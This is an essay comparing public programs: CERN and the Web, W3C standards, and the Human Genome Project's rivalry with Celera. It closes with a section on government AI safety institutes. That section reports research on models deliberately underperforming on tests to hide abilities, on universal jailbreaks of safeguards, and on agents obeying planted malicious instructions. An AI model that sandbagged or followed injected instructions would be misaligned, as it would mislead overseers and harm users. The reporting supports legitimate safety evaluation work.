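CERN had no private competitor because nobody could make money by colliding particles. Its rivals were other public laboratories, mostly American. Its success is good evidence that countries can share an expensive machine for decades, but it offers very little evidence about whether a public program can change the plans of competing firms.

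The members still provide most of CERN's money, more than a billion Swiss francs a year. CERN now wants to build a much larger successor to its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. In December 2025 it announced private pledges for the new collider, the first for one of its flagship projects. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's fund, and the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN Courier's *Private donors pledge support for FCC* (2026) describes the pledges as "potential contributions" of some €860 million. Heise online's *Gigantic LHC successor* puts the cost of the first phase at €16 billion, so the pledges would cover about 5% and the member states would still have to find most of the money. The Convention allows gifts only if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes,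 which would give CERN grounds to refuse a donor who wanted to keep results private.

### What the suppliers learned

CERN affects companies as a customer. It placed orders worth 14 billion Swiss francs with more than 30,000 suppliers between 1999 and 2024, according to *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Many of these orders were for routine services, but others were for magnets, vacuum systems and electronics that no manufacturer had made before.

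Most of the early evidence came from surveys of CERN's suppliers. In a 1984 survey, 160 high-tech suppliers reported that each franc CERN spent brought them about three francs in extra revenue and cost savings. More recently, CERN's procurement office surveyed 1,569 suppliers, and 72% of the 502 that replied reported better technical expertise. Satisfied suppliers may have been more likely to reply, and managers can only guess how their firms would have done without CERN.

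In *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures*, Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues used company accounts instead. They compared the results of about 365 LHC suppliers before and after each firm's first order, using data from 1991 to 2014. Since the first orders came in different years, firms still waiting for one served as a comparison group. The economists also adjusted for national growth and inflation.

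After their first order from CERN, high-tech suppliers invested more in intangible assets, a rough proxy for research, and made higher profits. Firms that sold CERN ordinary products showed no clear gain in either. This suggests that the high-tech suppliers learned from the difficult work, because the prestige of having CERN as a customer should have helped both groups. But patents rose in both groups, which fits the learning explanation less well.

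The size of the effect is harder to believe. Yearly revenue growth rose by an estimated €31 million after the first order, though the median annual revenue in the data was only €11 million. A few very large firms must account for much of that estimate. The sample also left out Swiss companies, about 30% of the suppliers, because they don't have to publish their accounts.

Rosemberg and colleagues compared 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with firms that had never supplied CERN. They matched the firms by country, industry, company type and size in the year before the order. Within five years, the suppliers' turnover had risen 14% more than the matched firms', their employment 13% more and their stock of patents 15% more. The extra patents took about four years to appear, a plausible delay if the suppliers were learning from the work.

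Matching firms on size and industry cannot rule out that those bidding for CERN contracts already had better engineers or plans to expand. CERN's purchasing rules may reduce this problem slightly because they favour firms from countries that have won less than their share of orders. Bastianin and Del Bo (2019) found that these political constraints, as well as technology, affected which firms supplied the LHC. The contracts probably caused some of the gain. A demanding public customer can make its suppliers better at their work, but CERN was not trying to change what they sold to other customers.

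### From a memo to the public domain

In March 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a British software engineer at CERN, proposed a system for sharing information among its scientists, who worked at universities in many countries and used computers that could not easily exchange documents. He later recalled that it was often easier to get information by asking colleagues over coffee. His group leader wrote "Vague but exciting" on the proposal. Berners-Lee had a working version by the end of 1990.

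Every page on the Web has an address. A program called a browser uses a common set of rules, HTTP, to request the page from the computer that stores it, known as a server. The page is ordinary text with tags, written in a language called HTML, that mark headings and links to other pages. Anyone can set up a server and link to anyone else's pages without asking permission.

Berners-Lee announced the software on the Internet in August 1991 and asked other programmers to write browsers for more kinds of computer. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which also had public funding, released the most successful one, Mosaic, in early 1993.

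By then people had begun to worry about who would own the Web. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* (2013), by the co-author of Berners-Lee's memoir, reports that Berners-Lee feared a commercial takeover and saw NCSA as the main threat. He first considered a GNU licence, according to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*. This kind of licence lets anyone use and change a program, but people who distribute a changed version have to share their changes on the same terms.

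On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors signed a declaration that put the Web's basic software in the public domain. It covered a simple browser, a server program and a library of code that other programmers could build into their own browsers. In the declaration, which Smith and Flückiger quote in *Licensing the Web*, CERN gave up "all intellectual property rights to this code".

From that day CERN could not charge for this software or take it back, even if a later director needed the money, and no company could buy exclusive rights to it from CERN. But the declaration did not stop firms from building closed products from the code and adding their own features, and it did not cover patents that belonged to others.

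CERN Courier's *CERN’s ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the release of the Web software to the Convention's rule on publishing results. The rule probably made openness feel natural at CERN, but the directors don't seem to have thought it required the release. When Berners-Lee announced the decision in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (1993), he stressed that it was not a precedent for other CERN software.

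CERN soon reconsidered its method, though not its aim. It kept the copyright in the next version of its server program, released in November 1994, and gave everyone a free licence. François Flückiger, who had taken over the Web team, told users that this would prevent others from turning free software into proprietary software. The licence did less than he said, because anyone could still release a modified version on their own terms if they credited CERN.

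### Gopher's fee

Gopher was the Web's main rival. Programmers at the University of Minnesota wrote it in about three weeks and released it in April 1991. It let people find documents on the Internet by choosing from text menus, which was simpler than using the Web. For two years it was far more popular than the Web.

In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that for-profit users would have to pay for Gopher. Users were furious, partly because they had contributed code for free. John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, had hoped scholarly journals would use Gopher. On 11 March he complained in *FYI* (Franks, 1993) that journals could not afford 7.5% of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. A journal with receipts of $200,000 would have owed $20,000, a tenth of its income. He called the fee a golden opportunity for "the WWW people", and CERN released its code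 seven weeks later.

Gopher's fee may not fully explain why it lost to the free Web. Berners-Lee, in a passage quoted by VDict (2001), blamed the fee more than Gopher's technical limits, but the fee was narrower than many people thought. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, pointed out in September that only commercial sites using the university's own server program needed a licence, and that other people had written free server programs (McCahill 1993).

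MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) gives other reasons for Gopher's decline. Gopher could not show pictures on its pages, which mattered more as modems got faster. Its core team never had more than six members, who also answered the university's computer help line. Gopher traffic still grew about elevenfold in 1993, after the fee, but Web traffic grew more than 3,400-fold from a tiny base and overtook Gopher's in the spring of 1994. The fee hurt Gopher's reputation at a very bad time, but the Web would quite possibly have overtaken it anyway.

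If CERN had charged for its Web software, programmers could have written their own from the published rules, as they did for Gopher. The resulting browsers and servers probably would not have worked together properly. CERN's newsletter gave this as a reason for the free release, saying that developers might otherwise "remake incompatible mistakes". Free code also reassured companies that nobody would bill them after they had built a business on the Web.

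CERN's release was unusually well timed. In May 1993 the Web had just over 70 servers, and Netscape, the first important browser company, was not founded until the following spring. By the end of 1994 there were 10,000 servers, 2,000 of them commercial, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*. Closed online services such as CompuServe and America Online had to connect their customers to the Web. Microsoft launched a closed service in 1995 and moved it onto the Web a year later. Along with Mosaic and cheaper computers, CERN's release was therefore an important cause of changes in what firms sold, even though CERN had no authority over those firms.

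### CERN leaves the Web

Berners-Lee and his colleague Robert Cailliau wanted CERN to lead the Web's development and thought this would take about 35 new programming posts. CERN's managers refused. In *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about*, Wenninger (2013) recalls that the member states were demanding lower staff costs to free money for the LHC, and that their delegates thought specialised institutes could take over the Web. When MIT offered Berners-Lee a director's post, Wenninger advised him to accept because CERN could not match it.

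Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) at MIT in October 1994. CERN was supposed to be its European host. But on 16 December the CERN Council approved the LHC, and CERN gave up the role, according to CSS-Tricks. INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, took CERN's place in April 1995.

This was a reasonable decision for a physics laboratory, and physicists at the LHC discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. But the decision exposed a weakness in relying on spin-offs. When money was short, CERN protected its main purpose, which did not include the Web. Cailliau had begun asking the European Union for support in 1992 or 1993 but met with a lack of interest, which Wenninger blames on Europe's national telephone monopolies.

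The W3C says it began with support from the Pentagon's DARPA and the European Commission. Its members also paid annual fees, at first $50,000 for a large company and $5,000 for a small one or a non-profit. Members wrote standards in working groups, and the W3C called these standards Recommendations because it could not enforce them.

### Netscape, Microsoft and the tags

Netscape and Microsoft both built on NCSA's publicly funded work. Netscape hired most of Mosaic's programmers in 1994. Microsoft licensed Mosaic's code and in August 1995 released Internet Explorer, which it soon gave away and later built into Windows.

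A browser generally ignores any HTML tag it does not recognise, so a company could easily add its own tags without breaking older browsers. Web designers would start to use a new tag, people with a different browser would see a worse page, and the rival company would have to copy the tag. By the time a committee discussed it, thousands of pages might depend on it.

Images had spread this way before Netscape existed. In February 1993 Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's authors, proposed a tag for putting pictures on a page. Berners-Lee and others suggested more general designs, but Andreessen went ahead with his own, and browsers still use it. The table shows how long some popular features existed before anyone published a standard or a draft for them.

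| Feature | First major browser | Published specification |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on the page | Mosaic, 1993 | 1995 |
| Choice of font size | Netscape, 1994 | 1997 |
| Several pages in one window (frames) | Netscape, 1996 | 1997 |
| Fetching new data without reloading the page | Internet Explorer, 1999 | 2006 (draft) |

The W3C's first HTML standard, published in January 1997, was explicitly a record of common practice as of early 1996. It was useful to smaller firms that wanted to build a compatible browser, but Netscape and Microsoft had already made most of the choices in it.

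Style sheets are the best example of the W3C leading. In October 1994 Håkon Wium Lie, then at CERN, proposed keeping a page's fonts, colours and layout separate from its text. The W3C published a standard for this, CSS, in December 1996. Netscape had preferred its own system but gave it up. Even so, no browser supported nearly all of the first version of CSS until 2000, and designers spent years working around browser faults.

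Open standards did not stop one company from dominating the browser market. By about 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users, and Microsoft then took five years to release its next major version. Scientific American's claim that no company, "not even Microsoft", ever out-developed the Web's volunteers is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's dominance in those years. The US government's antitrust case, rather than the W3C, dealt with Microsoft's conduct. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through its treatment of Netscape. CERN's release and the published standards still mattered because they let newcomers enter the market. When the non-profit Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, it did not need Microsoft's permission to display the same pages.

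### Who writes HTML

In the early 2000s the W3C tried to move the Web to a stricter language, XHTML 2, which was not compatible with existing pages. Browser makers had little reason to support it, since their users would gain nothing at first. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and the Norwegian company Opera proposed extending the old HTML instead, and the participants voted the proposal down. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple started their own group, the WHATWG.

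The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as its starting point in 2007 and abandoned XHTML 2 two years later. For most of the 2010s each body published its own version of HTML. The versions gradually diverged, and browser makers followed the WHATWG's. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate standard and to contribute to the WHATWG's instead. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla control that standard through the WHATWG's steering group.

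The W3C mostly followed browser makers on HTML itself, by the tests used for the other cases. It succeeded when they wanted a common answer and failed when it asked them to do something they saw no use for. A public body that can only agree with the largest firms does not control them, although it is fair to argue that a voluntary standard should follow browser makers, because their engineers know what can be built.

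### Patents and accessibility

The W3C has a stronger record on patents. In 2001 it published a draft policy that would have allowed some standards to include patented technology whose owners charged "reasonable" fees. Many programmers objected, since people who give software away cannot pay a fee for each copy. Under the final policy, in force since 2004, a company that joins a working group must license any patent essential to the resulting standard without charge, unless it names the patent and excludes it by a deadline. Large firms gave up possible income by agreeing to this, which is good evidence that the W3C shaped their behaviour. The WHATWG adopted similar commitments in 2017.

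The W3C's policy binds only the companies that take part, so others could still try to charge patent fees on the Web even though its inventors had given away their own rights. In 2003 a jury ordered Microsoft to pay $521 million for infringing a patent on running interactive programs inside a web page. The patent belonged to the University of California, a public university, which had licensed it to a small company, Eolas. Neither had made any promise to the W3C. The W3C asked the patent office to re-examine the patent, but the dispute lasted until 2012, when another jury declared the patent invalid after Berners-Lee had testified.

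The other part of the defence is accessibility for disabled people. The W3C began an accessibility program in 1997, with money from the US government and the European Commission, and published its first guidelines in 1999. They require, for example, a written description of each picture, which software can read aloud to a blind person. Browser makers competing for the average user would have had much less reason to write such rules.

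The W3C also used accessibility to defend its most disputed standard, which lets browsers play copy-protected films. Google, Microsoft and Netflix had proposed the system in 2012, and the main browsers already supported it when the W3C approved it in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from the W3C in protest. Berners-Lee argued that the companies would have gone ahead anyway, and that working inside the W3C at least let others press for privacy and access for disabled users. He was probably right about the companies, so the approval had little effect on whether browsers adopted copy protection.

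The accessibility guidelines have more force because governments adopted them. US federal agencies have had to meet a version of them since January 2018, and a 2016 European directive led to similar requirements for public bodies in the EU. Most private sites still fall short. In 2025 WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, tested the home pages of a million popular sites and found detectable failures on 94.8% of them.

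## The Human Genome Project and Celera

The scientists of the Human Genome Project gave their data away while a company, Celera, was using it to compete with them, whereas CERN had given the Web away before any company had built a business on it. The scientists had no authority over Celera, but they could publish the information Celera wanted to sell, free of charge.

### Reading DNA in pieces

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters of four kinds, and sequencing it means working out their order. No machine can read a whole chromosome in one pass. In the late 1990s machines read about 550 letters at a time, so laboratories broke many copies of the DNA at random, read the fragments and had a computer join those whose ends matched. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle.

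Repeated sequences make it hard to put DNA fragments back in order. Suppose someone cuts several copies of "the cat sat on the mat while the dog sat on the rug" into three-word strips. The strip "sat on the" could be followed by either "mat" or "rug". Human DNA is full of much longer repeats.

The public project worked clone by clone. Its scientists cut the genome into large pieces of about 170,000 letters, copied each piece in bacteria and mapped where it belonged. They then broke each piece into fragments and reassembled it separately. In the example, this is like cutting the sentence at "while" and reassembling each half separately, so that the cat's mat and the dog's rug never get mixed up.

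Celera chose the whole-genome shotgun method, which breaks up the whole genome at once without mapping it first. To deal with repeated sequences, Celera read both ends of fragments of known length, about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters. Knowing the distance between the two ends let it position them relative to each other even when a repeated sequence lay between them.

The public project had considered and rejected this method. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who all ran large public sequencing laboratories, explain in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that mapping was a small part of the total cost. They feared that skipping it would leave gaps that were expensive to close later.

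### The public plan and the first patents

The project officially began in 1990, with a budget of about $200 million a year for 15 years and a target completion date of 2005, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). NIH led it in the United States, with the Department of Energy as junior partner. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, later became the other main funder, so the program was not purely governmental. NIH and the Trust together paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

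A dispute about ownership started almost at once. In 1991 NIH applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments that Craig Venter, then an NIH scientist, had sequenced with colleagues. Nobody knew what most of the genes did. James Watson, the project's first director, hated the idea of patenting them and soon resigned. The patent office rejected the applications in 1992, and a new NIH director later abandoned them, but by then several companies were filing applications of their own.

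Some companies did not want such patents. The drug maker Merck worried that it would need permission from dozens of patent holders before it could study a disease. In 1994 it announced that it would pay for Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis to read gene fragments and put them in a public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck was therefore funding free data before the public project had a firm rule on data release.

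### The Bermuda agreement

About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996, when 99% of the human genome was still unread. US policy allowed laboratories to keep their data private for six months. Waterston and the British biologist John Sulston proposed releasing it every day, as they already did in their joint work on the DNA of a small worm. Daily release had helped laboratories on that project catch errors and avoid reading the same stretch twice.

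Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard. Large centres would automatically release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters, preferably daily, and would send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. People soon called this the 24-hour rule.

Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether its machine was working. Venter also objected to releasing unchecked results. Sulston answered that the daily data was only a preliminary version, which people could ignore. This answer was reasonable for specialists, but less so for a doctor who came across an error.

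The agreement was also meant to discourage patents, because publishing a raw sequence makes it harder to claim later as a new invention. But NIH could not simply forbid its grantees to patent, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let them own inventions made with federal money. In April 1996, NIH made rapid release a condition of its sequencing grants and warned that it would watch for patents on large blocks of raw sequence. Its grantees seem to have avoided such patents, but public laboratories continued to patent many genes whose function they had worked out.

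The rule was less strict in practice than its reputation suggests. In 1997, some centres were still releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the agreement became famous largely because the project's leaders later used it to defend themselves against Celera.

The Human Genome Project changed government policy in Germany, where the research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to sequence data. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, and Ari Patrinos of the Energy Department wrote that a country with such a rule was not really taking part in the project. Within a year Germany exempted its sequencing laboratories from the rule. Germany later said it could not trace any patent to the early access.

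The threat of exclusion worked on laboratories and governments that wanted to take part in the project. The Bermuda agreement did not apply to a company that needed no grant, just as the NIH guidelines on gene splicing had not bound Genentech.

### Venter's company

In May 1998 Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years at far lower cost than the public project. The company would use a new Perkin-Elmer machine that could run around the clock.

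Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent a limited number of promising genes. It also promised to release its sequence every three months. Venter told Time that the company would "give it to the public for free" (*Venter's Bold Venture*). When the public scientists complained that the releases would be quarterly rather than daily, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. He also suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse genome instead.

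Some people called for an end to federal funding. A House subcommittee held a hearing in June on whether the private plan had made the public one redundant. Olson testified that there was no new science to judge yet. "What we have is a press release," he said, according to Seachrist's report in the trade publication BioWorld. Collins warned that a company's shareholders might decide to stop giving data away, and Celera in fact never made its quarterly releases.

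### The public side speeds up

Collins presented a faster plan on 14 September 1998, which Goodman's *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* calls bold. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, sets a target of finishing the project by the end of 2003, two years early, and producing a "working draft" by the end of 2001. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the American side asked for more. In 1999 the funders concentrated the work in five large centres. The public laboratories also bought the new machines from Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, which was therefore supplying both sides.

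The draft, a rough version full of gaps, was a change of policy. Until then the project had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. But a competitor was about to put the genome behind a paywall, which gave the public scientists a strong reason to publish most of it quickly and repair it later. They had their draft ready by June 2000, about 18 months before their new deadline.

Celera deserves less credit for the final date. Sulston and Waterston already thought in 1996 that they could finish before 2005, and Perkin-Elmer would presumably have sold its machines to the public laboratories in any case. However, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Collins thought the project was behind schedule in the mid-1990s. Without Celera, the public project probably would not have released a draft in 2000, but it might have finished only a year or two later than it did.

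### A statement and a sell-off

On 14 March 2000 President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to "raw fundamental data on the human genome". Investors took this as an attack on gene patents. *Biotech takes a beating* (CNNfn, 2000) reported that the Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12% that day and Celera's shares fell 25%, to $142. *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* (Lewis) puts the fall in Celera's shares at 19%.

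The White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) was much milder than the reaction to it. It announced no new policy and said that patents and similar protection for "gene-based inventions" would also be important. Clinton's science advisers had foreseen the misunderstanding, but his press secretary made it worse. Talks on a collaboration between the Human Genome Project and Celera had broken down earlier that month, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Clinton and Blair make human genome plea*, though a presidential adviser denied that the statement was connected to the breakdown.

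The two politicians were only partly responsible for the fall. Biotechnology shares had risen about 37% since January, and analysts also blamed investors for taking profits. Even at $142, Celera's shares were trading at twenty times their lowest price in the previous year. BioWorld's Seachrist reported that the biotechnology index regained 3% the next day.

### A negotiated tie

Patrinos then brokered a truce. On 26 June 2000 Venter and Collins joined Clinton at the White House, with Blair on a video link, to announce what the White House (2000) called the first survey of the entire human genome. Neither side had finished its sequence. The public draft still had many gaps, and the project took until April 2003 to complete it.

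The two groups published their papers in February 2001, the public one in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. *Science* allowed Celera to keep the underlying data on its own website instead of in a public database, on condition that academic researchers could use it free of charge.

### How much of Celera's genome was public?

Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports that the company read 27 million fragments in nine months, enough to cover the genome 5.1 times on average. If the fragments are random, the share of letters left unread is about *e* to the power of minus the coverage, or 0.6% at 5.1-fold coverage. That would leave nearly 18 million letters missing by chance alone, in many small gaps.

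Celera therefore downloaded the public project's sequence, cut it by computer into pieces of 550 letters and mixed these with its own. Celera disclosed this in its paper. The argument that followed was about how much the added pieces had contributed.

Waterston and colleagues pointed out that Celera had cut the public data into pieces that each overlapped the next by exactly half, rather than at random. The pieces covered each public stretch twice and left no gaps, whereas random pieces with the same coverage would have missed about 13% of the letters. They argued that this made the public sequence trivial to reassemble, and tested the argument on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. Celera's scientists repeated the test under harder conditions. For each figure in the table, half of the reassembled sequence lies in unbroken stretches at least that long.

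| Test on chromosome 22 | Length of stretch (letters) |
|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues: random pieces, twofold coverage | under 2,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues: random pieces, fivefold coverage | 11,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues: evenly cut pieces, twofold coverage | 421,000 |
| Celera: evenly cut pieces, exact matches only | 2,488,500 |
| Celera: evenly cut pieces, some errors allowed | 256,000 |
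| Celera: same, mixed with pieces of the other chromosomes | 20,400 |

Celera scientists Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that chromosome 22 was a misleading test because its sequence was already finished and it made up only about 1% of the genome, whereas most of the public data came in short, unordered stretches with errors. A program that tolerates errors also confuses similar repeats, and a whole genome has far more of these. Celera's paired fragments, they said, had put everything in order over long distances. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered groups more than 3.56 million letters long, compared with 270,000 for the public draft.

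Both sides were partly right. Celera's paired reads clearly added information that the public draft lacked. But Celera published two versions of the genome, and it based all its biological findings on the one made by first sorting fragments into 3,845 regions using the public project's map. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither version was a completely "pure" use of their method. The 2001 paper was therefore weak evidence that Celera could have assembled the genome on its own.

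Later work gave the whole-genome shotgun method better support. Celera assembled the mouse genome from its own fragments in 2001. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004) describes the new human version that Celera then made from its own data and the end sequences of large clones. *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004) reports that this did little to impress a critic from the public project.

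The public project's free data certainly made Celera's work cheaper. Venter had based his original predictions on tenfold coverage, but the company stopped at about half that. The project would have found it hard to keep this benefit from its main competitor without also hiding the data from everyone else.

### What was left to sell

The same free data left Celera with little exclusive information. Of the 27,882 human genes known by 2009, only 1,682, or 6%, were ever available only from Celera, according to Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. It was widely known in 2001 that the public project would sequence those too by 2003.

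Drug companies nevertheless paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to Celera's data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Venter said three drug companies had signed up "knowing damn well" that the data would be free in two years, because they did not want to wait. But the advantage of subscribing shrank every month as more data became free. Venter left in 2002 as the company turned toward developing drugs, and in 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and released its data.

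Celera also ended up with few patents. Maxson Jones and colleagues count only 15 DNA patents for Venter from human genome sequencing, mostly from his years at an earlier institute. The public project had shaped Celera's business by giving away a close substitute for its product. To do this, it needed laboratories large enough to keep up with the company, and a rule about openness could not have provided them.

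### Williams's comparison

The economist Heidi Williams measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research, using the two years in which only Celera held the sequences of some genes. Celera relied on contracts rather than patents. Academics could use its data for non-commercial work if they agreed not to pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

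Williams first compared Celera's 1,682 genes with 2,851 others that the public project had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, an average of 1.2 publications had linked each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. About 3.0% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because public scientists had deliberately targeted genes that looked medically important and left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the differences shrank to roughly 20 to 30%.

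She then followed the same genes over time. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after the public project released it, and stayed higher. Finally, she compared two groups of Celera genes, 1,047 that became public in 2002 and 635 that became public in 2003. She found no sign in their earlier publication records that one group was more promising than the other. The later group caught up in publications per year, but the share of its genes with a known link to a trait remained lower. The extra year of restrictions seems to have prevented about a year of research that nobody later made up, although some of these differences are statistically weak.

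Williams cautions that researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. Her study also takes Celera's existence as given. If the race brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, the benefit could easily outweigh the damage to research on 6% of the genes. She suggests that a government could have kept the benefit and avoided the damage by paying Celera a fee to release its data.

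*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found no important effect of gene patents, on average, on later research or products, which complicates the idea that such patents hold back later work. The study compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. It also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly decides which genes are patented.

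Both results can be true. A patent application makes the sequence public, and many academics ignore patents in their daily work, whereas Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could see the data. If this explains the difference, the Bermuda agreement did more good by making data available than by discouraging patents, even though many of its supporters cared a great deal about patents.

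These comparisons are better evidence of the value of openness than the most quoted figure for the whole project. Coral (2024), in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, recommends the genome project as a model for AI and cites an estimate that $3.8 billion of public money helped generate $796 billion of economic activity. That estimate covers a whole industry, some of which would have existed even if only Celera had sequenced the genome, so the $796 billion cannot all be a return on the public spending.

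### Five per cent for ethics

The project's leaders also tried to influence how people would use genetic knowledge. From the start they set aside 3% of the budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and the share rose to 5% in 1992. With a budget of $200 million a year, those shares came to about $6 million and $10 million.

A fixed share of the budget protects research on ethics from managers who need money for something else. At the Atomic Energy Commission, Milton Shaw had been free to cut safety studies of ordinary reactors to pay for work on the breeder reactor. But a fixed share also ties spending on ethics to the cost of the science, which may have little to do with how many ethical problems need attention.

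The money paid lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study questions such as who should see the result of a genetic test, and largely created an academic field. One of the program's advisory task forces recommended in 1993 that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse people cover, and another called in 1997 for closer oversight of genetic tests.

The law most clearly connected with this work is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people. It does not cover life or disability insurance. Advisers to the program had recommended similar protections in 1995, but patient groups and Collins also lobbied for years, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

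Coral's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the genome project some credit for an earlier law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The act limited how group health plans could use genetic information, but its main purpose was to help workers keep their insurance when they changed jobs, and Congress would very likely have passed it without the project.

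Critics complained that the ELSI program had no power over the science it studied. Its researchers could not delay a sequencing project or attach conditions to a grant, and the agencies that ran the genome project also controlled the ethics budget. In 1992 a House committee objected that the program had no proper way to turn its studies into policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the program's working group, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over the group's independence.

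The program's defenders rightly point out that sequencing a reference genome harmed nobody, and that only a law could restrain the insurers and employers who might misuse genetic information. Their defense is weaker for genetic tests. When Myriad Genetics began selling a test for inherited breast cancer risk in 1996, ELSI researchers could study how women reacted to their results, but they had no say in how the company sold the test.

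## Public AI safety institutes since 2023

The governments that founded AI safety institutes from 2023 onward wanted their own scientists to examine the most capable AI models before the public could use them. The genome project's ethics researchers, by contrast, could study a genetic test only after a company had put it on sale. The British and American institutes have often examined models before release, but only when companies agreed to give them access, and neither institute can force a company to withhold a model.

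The institutes mainly test models before release, carry out or fund alignment research, advise ministers, and study safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping someone make, say, a chemical weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also hopes to affect how companies develop AI, and judging whether it has done so requires separate evidence.

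A test usually has two parts. The testers first find out what the model can do, preferably using a version without safeguards, since they learn little about its abilities when it refuses to answer. They might give it 100 hacking exercises and compare its score with those of last year's models. Then they turn the safeguards on and try to get past them. The most serious flaw they can find is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question in some field.

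Alignment is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment that AISI researchers published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart from the others. A little extra training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This method also requires a company's permission to retrain its model, which is a much bigger request than permission to ask the model questions.

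### Changes of name and purpose

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech.

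The name change affected AISI's technical work less than it might seem. AISI still lists safeguards, alignment and control among its research topics, and funds outside scientists through its Alignment Project. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the government pays less than those companies.

The US institute changed more. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as part of NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to keep testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also to study foreign AI systems and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

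That September, CAISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they came across. The finding may well be right, but it also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American AI, so by then the center was working both to reduce accidents and to keep the industry American.

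In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

### Canada, Japan and the European Union

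*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, mainly funds and coordinates research. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a government information technology agency and is best known for its guides to evaluating AI systems and attacking them in tests. Unlike these institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act.

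| Body | Part of | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK science and technology department | No | No |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | No | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian industry department | No | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government IT agency | No | No |
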